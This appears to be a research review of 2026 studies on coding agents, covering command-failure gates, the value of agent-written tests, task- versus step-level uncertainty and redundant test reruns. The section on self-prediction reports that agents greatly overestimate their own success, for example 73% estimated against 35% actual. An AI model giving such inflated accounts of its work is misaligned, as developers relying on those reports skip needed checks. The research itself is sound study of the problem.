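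Separating reasoning from commands helps because the reasoning before a failing command tends to be more uncertain than usual, while the command itself tends to be less uncertain than usual. On SWE-bench Verified, the separation raised the AUROC for Qwen3-Coder-480B from 0.71 to 0.76, and a second way of training the draft model gave 0.77. The agent's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.57, and a method that uses the agent's token probabilities had 0.82.

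The gate reduced errors and token use, but not at the same level of success. DA-Code is a set of data-science tasks.

| Qwen3-Coder-480B | SWE-bench Verified, no gate | With gate | DA-Code, no gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands that failed | 21% | 15% | 14% | 6% |
| Tokens per task | – | −14% | – | −19% |
| Tasks solved | 49% | 44% | 64% | 63% |

Grotov and Malykh give two reasons for the fall in success. A new plan does not always make the task succeed, and some of the blocked commands would have worked. On SWE-bench Verified, the gate blocked 72% of the commands that would have failed and 14% of those that would have worked. Out of every 100 commands, it blocked about 15 that would have failed and 11 that would have worked.

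Only 6 failing commands would then get past the gate, yet 15% of commands still failed. If each blocked command led to one replacement, about 35% of the replacements must have failed too. The same calculation for DA-Code gives 7%, which may explain why success hardly changed there.

A third reason may be that failed commands are often useful. The researchers counted a command as an error if it returned any exit code other than 0, the code for normal completion. A test that finds a bug or a script that reproduces the crash in a bug report usually returns a nonzero code. A gate trained on these labels could therefore block the commands that would show the agent its change is wrong.

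The savings also look smaller when measured per solved task. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent used 14% fewer tokens with selective checking but solved 10% fewer tasks, so it used only about 4% fewer tokens per solved task, compared with 18% fewer on DA-Code. All the figures come from single runs, so the 5-point fall in the solve rate could be partly chance. It's unclear how the gate was tested, because the paper describes a deployment but its appendix refers to a "gate simulation".

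### Do agents that write more tests solve more tasks?

In a study of six models on SWE-bench Verified, writing more test files was not associated with solving more tasks. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 recorded attempts in Mini-SWE-agent, which suggests testing edge cases but lets the model decide whether to do so.

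| Model | Tasks on which it wrote test files | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

This comparison can't show whether tests help, because the models also differ in many other ways. Comparing solved tasks with failed ones can't show it either. Agents ran their new tests an average of 6.5 times on tasks they failed to solve and 4.8 times on those they solved, probably because hard tasks lead to more testing.

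Chen and colleagues therefore changed the instructions, telling two models to write at least one new test file and two others to write none. They then compared each model's new results with its original results on the same 500 tasks.

| Model and instruction | Tasks solved, before and after | 95% interval for the change, in points | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, write tests | 359, 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 | +9.0% |
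| Gemini 3 Pro, write tests | 371, 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, write no tests | 317, 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, write no tests | 300, 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in tasks solved was statistically significant, but the intervals include a loss of several points, so test files may still help. Kimi and DeepSeek together gained 91 tasks and lost 113 when they stopped writing tests, an imbalance that chance would produce about one time in seven. Even if the loss is real, writing tests used many tokens for each extra task solved, about 12 million input tokens with either model.

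GPT-5.2's total did not change because it solved 27 new tasks but no longer solved 27 others. The instruction may not have caused these differences, since an agent's results also vary when the setup stays the same. In experiments by Zou and colleagues, MiniMax-M2.7 solved 75.5% of tasks in an average run and 82.2% in at least one of three identical runs.

The study measures only one kind of testing, the writing of test files. Agents told not to write test files could still run the project's own tests or try out a line of code at the command line. The study also detected test files partly by name, so a check in a file with another name would not count. GPT-5.2's 2.4% therefore does not show that it submitted its changes untested.

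Many of these files mainly printed values for the model to read, unlike ordinary tests. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files for a task it went on to solve, they contained an average of 20 statements that print a value and 5 that check one. The model has to judge whether the printed values are right, so a pipeline that uses only pass or fail results would miss much of what the agent learned. Between 8% and 31% of the commands that ran these files returned an error code, depending on the model and whether it solved the task, and a gate like the one from Grotov and Malykh is meant to block such commands.

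Test quality probably matters more than the number of tests, since in *EXECCRITIC* mostly valid tests helped a repair agent and mostly invalid ones hurt it.

### Agents' predictions of their own success

An agent could decide when to test by estimating its chance of success, but current estimates are far too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a second agent running the same model estimate the first agent's chance of success on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. It gave estimates before the work began, at three points during it, and after it ended. The second agent could read the project but not run code. In one version of the final review, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

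| Average estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **True success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

Estimation errors this large would lead developers using the ship-by-default rule to skip worthwhile tests. Accepting GPT-5.2-Codex's 73% estimate would rule out any test that costs more than 27% of the loss from shipping faulty code. At the true rate, tests costing up to 65% of that loss would be worth running.

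The estimates also did little to separate good attempts from bad ones. Estimates made after the work had AUROCs of 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 for the three models, in the order of the table. Estimates made before the work had slightly higher AUROCs, at 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. For one task, in the web browser qutebrowser, the model first estimated a 45% chance of success because it did not know the exact name of a setting. After seeing a tidy change, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the change was wrong. The drop in AUROC is only suggestive, because with 22 to 35 successes per model the intervals are wide. GPT-5.2-Codex's 0.62, for example, has an interval of 0.50 to 0.75.

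Confidence fell during the work by about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones, so a drop was not a useful warning either. Claude's estimates fell by 46 points on successful attempts and 38 on failed ones. A rule that stopped or tested an attempt whenever confidence dropped would interrupt many successful ones.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs brought the estimates closer to the truth. In one case, a standard reviewer estimated an 85% chance that a one-line fix for OpenLibrary, a library catalogue, was correct. The reviewer looking for bugs found that a later function would still drop the new field and estimated 25%. The fix failed. Looking for bugs took about twice as many steps as a standard review and cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

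Asking GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs lowered its confidence estimates by 11 points for good changes and 12 for bad ones, so it would not help a gate decide which changes to test. Recalibration corrected the average estimate with far less computation. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more for bad changes than for good ones, and AUROC rose to 0.57 and 0.64, respectively, but neither improvement was statistically significant.

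### Does uncertainty belong to the task or the step?

A gate that chooses individual steps to check is useful only if the outcome is more uncertain at some steps than at others. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, found that the uncertainty depended mostly on the task rather than the step. They studied agents that only had to find the files that needed changing. They picked 190 points in recorded attempts at 38 tasks, restarted the agent eight times from each point, and measured how much its success at finding the files varied.

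Some of this variation depends on the average result, because the results of an agent that always succeeds can't vary. With that effect removed, differences between tasks explained 64% of the remaining variation, compared with 20% expected by chance. The position of the step and the type of tool explained almost none of it.

Uncertainty about the next action was only weakly correlated with uncertainty about the outcome (−0.09, with an interval that includes zero), so it could not be used as a substitute. This is plausible because an agent may be uncertain which of two searches to run when both lead to the right file, or confident in a search that leads to the wrong one.

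These results support running more checks on some tasks than on others, but it is hard to know which tasks to check more. When He and colleagues tried to predict success from the task and repository alone, the AUROC on unfamiliar repositories was 0.48, no better than guessing.

The study doesn't rule out that a few steps are decisive. None of the 190 estimated step effects was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but with eight restarts from each point, the study could reliably detect only very large effects. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, the estimated difference between two points in an attempt would have a standard error of 25 percentage points. Finding files also involves no editing or testing, while MiniMax-M2.7 seemed to benefit most from checks in the closing steps, which come after both. SWE-Verifier's gate might also work partly by picking out whole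 tasks rather than individual steps, since it can score one attempt low throughout and another high throughout.

When He and colleagues let a model see the rest of an attempt, it blamed a later step in 59 of 70 cases, and the average shift was about half the length of the attempt. Training a step-level gate on labels from a judge that has seen how the attempt ended may therefore make the gate check the wrong steps.

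### Keeping track of what has been tested

Some wasteful test runs can be detected without a confidence score. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that agents reran the same tests without having changed their patch on 50% to 83% of 300 SWE-bench Verified tasks, depending on the agent. On one Django task, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran a test eight times and hit the same module error every time.

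The repeats accounted for under 1% of the cost per task in Claude Code and 3% to 5% in Mini-SWE-agent. These figures count only tokens, so skipping the repeats could save a larger share of the time in a project with a slow test suite. Hu and colleagues also wrote general instructions against the repeats and two other wasteful habits, which cut the total cost by 8% to 42%. The largest savings exceed the cost of all three habits combined, so the instructions must have shortened the attempts in other ways.

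A verifier can encourage this kind of repetition. In an example from *SWE-Verifier*, an agent had just confirmed a reported bug by running the faulty function on two web addresses from the report. The researchers preferred that it next repeat the same test on the unchanged code, which would have given the agent no new information. They defend this choice as safer than the two hasty rewrites that were also available.

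The opposite mistake is to rely on a passing test result after the code has changed. Zou and colleagues describe four attempts by MiniMax-M2.7 to fix how astropy, an astronomy library, reads units of measurement. In all four, the model reached a version that worked on the examples in the bug report. In two, it submitted that version and succeeded. In the other two, it then removed a regenerated file while tidying up, submitted the rest without testing again, and failed.

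A pipeline could catch both mistakes by recording the exact state of the files at each test run. It can skip a repeat run if nothing has changed since the last one, unless the tests give varying results or the last run stopped early. It should rerun the tests before submitting if anything has changed since they last passed.
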